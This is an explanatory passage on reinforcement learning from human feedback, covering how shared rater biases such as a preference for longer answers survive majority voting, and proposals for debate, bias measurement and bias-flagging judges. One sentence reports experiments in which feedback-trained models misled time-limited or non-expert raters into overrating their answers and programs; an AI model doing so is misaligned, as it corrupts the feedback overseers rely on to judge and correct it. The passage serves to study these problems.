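Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. If each rater has a 65% chance of choosing the longer of two equally good answers, a majority vote among 101 raters will choose it about 99.9% of the time. Recording the proportion of votes instead of the majority choice avoids this exaggeration, but the reward model still learns to score the longer answer 0.62 higher.

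Raters could also have help with each judgement, as in the debates that Irving and Askell proposed. Lang and colleagues suggest letting the rater question the AI system about what it did, but getting reliable answers is an unsolved problem. Raters may need such help more as models improve. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which models trained on human feedback misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

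Developers can also use better questions to measure the biases they need to model. To measure the effect of length, a developer could show raters pairs of answers that differ only in padding, then subtract the difference in ratings from the scores of other answers. This correction would work only if raters react to padding the same way when the answers also differ in content.

A judge that detects bias could point out the suspected mistake and let the rater choose again, instead of silently reducing the weight of the rater's choice. Someone who has just seen why Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller will probably change their answer, while someone who does prefer blunt advice can keep theirs. An experiment could give half the raters these warnings, silently adjust β for the other half, and later ask both groups which of the two resulting models they would rather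 use.
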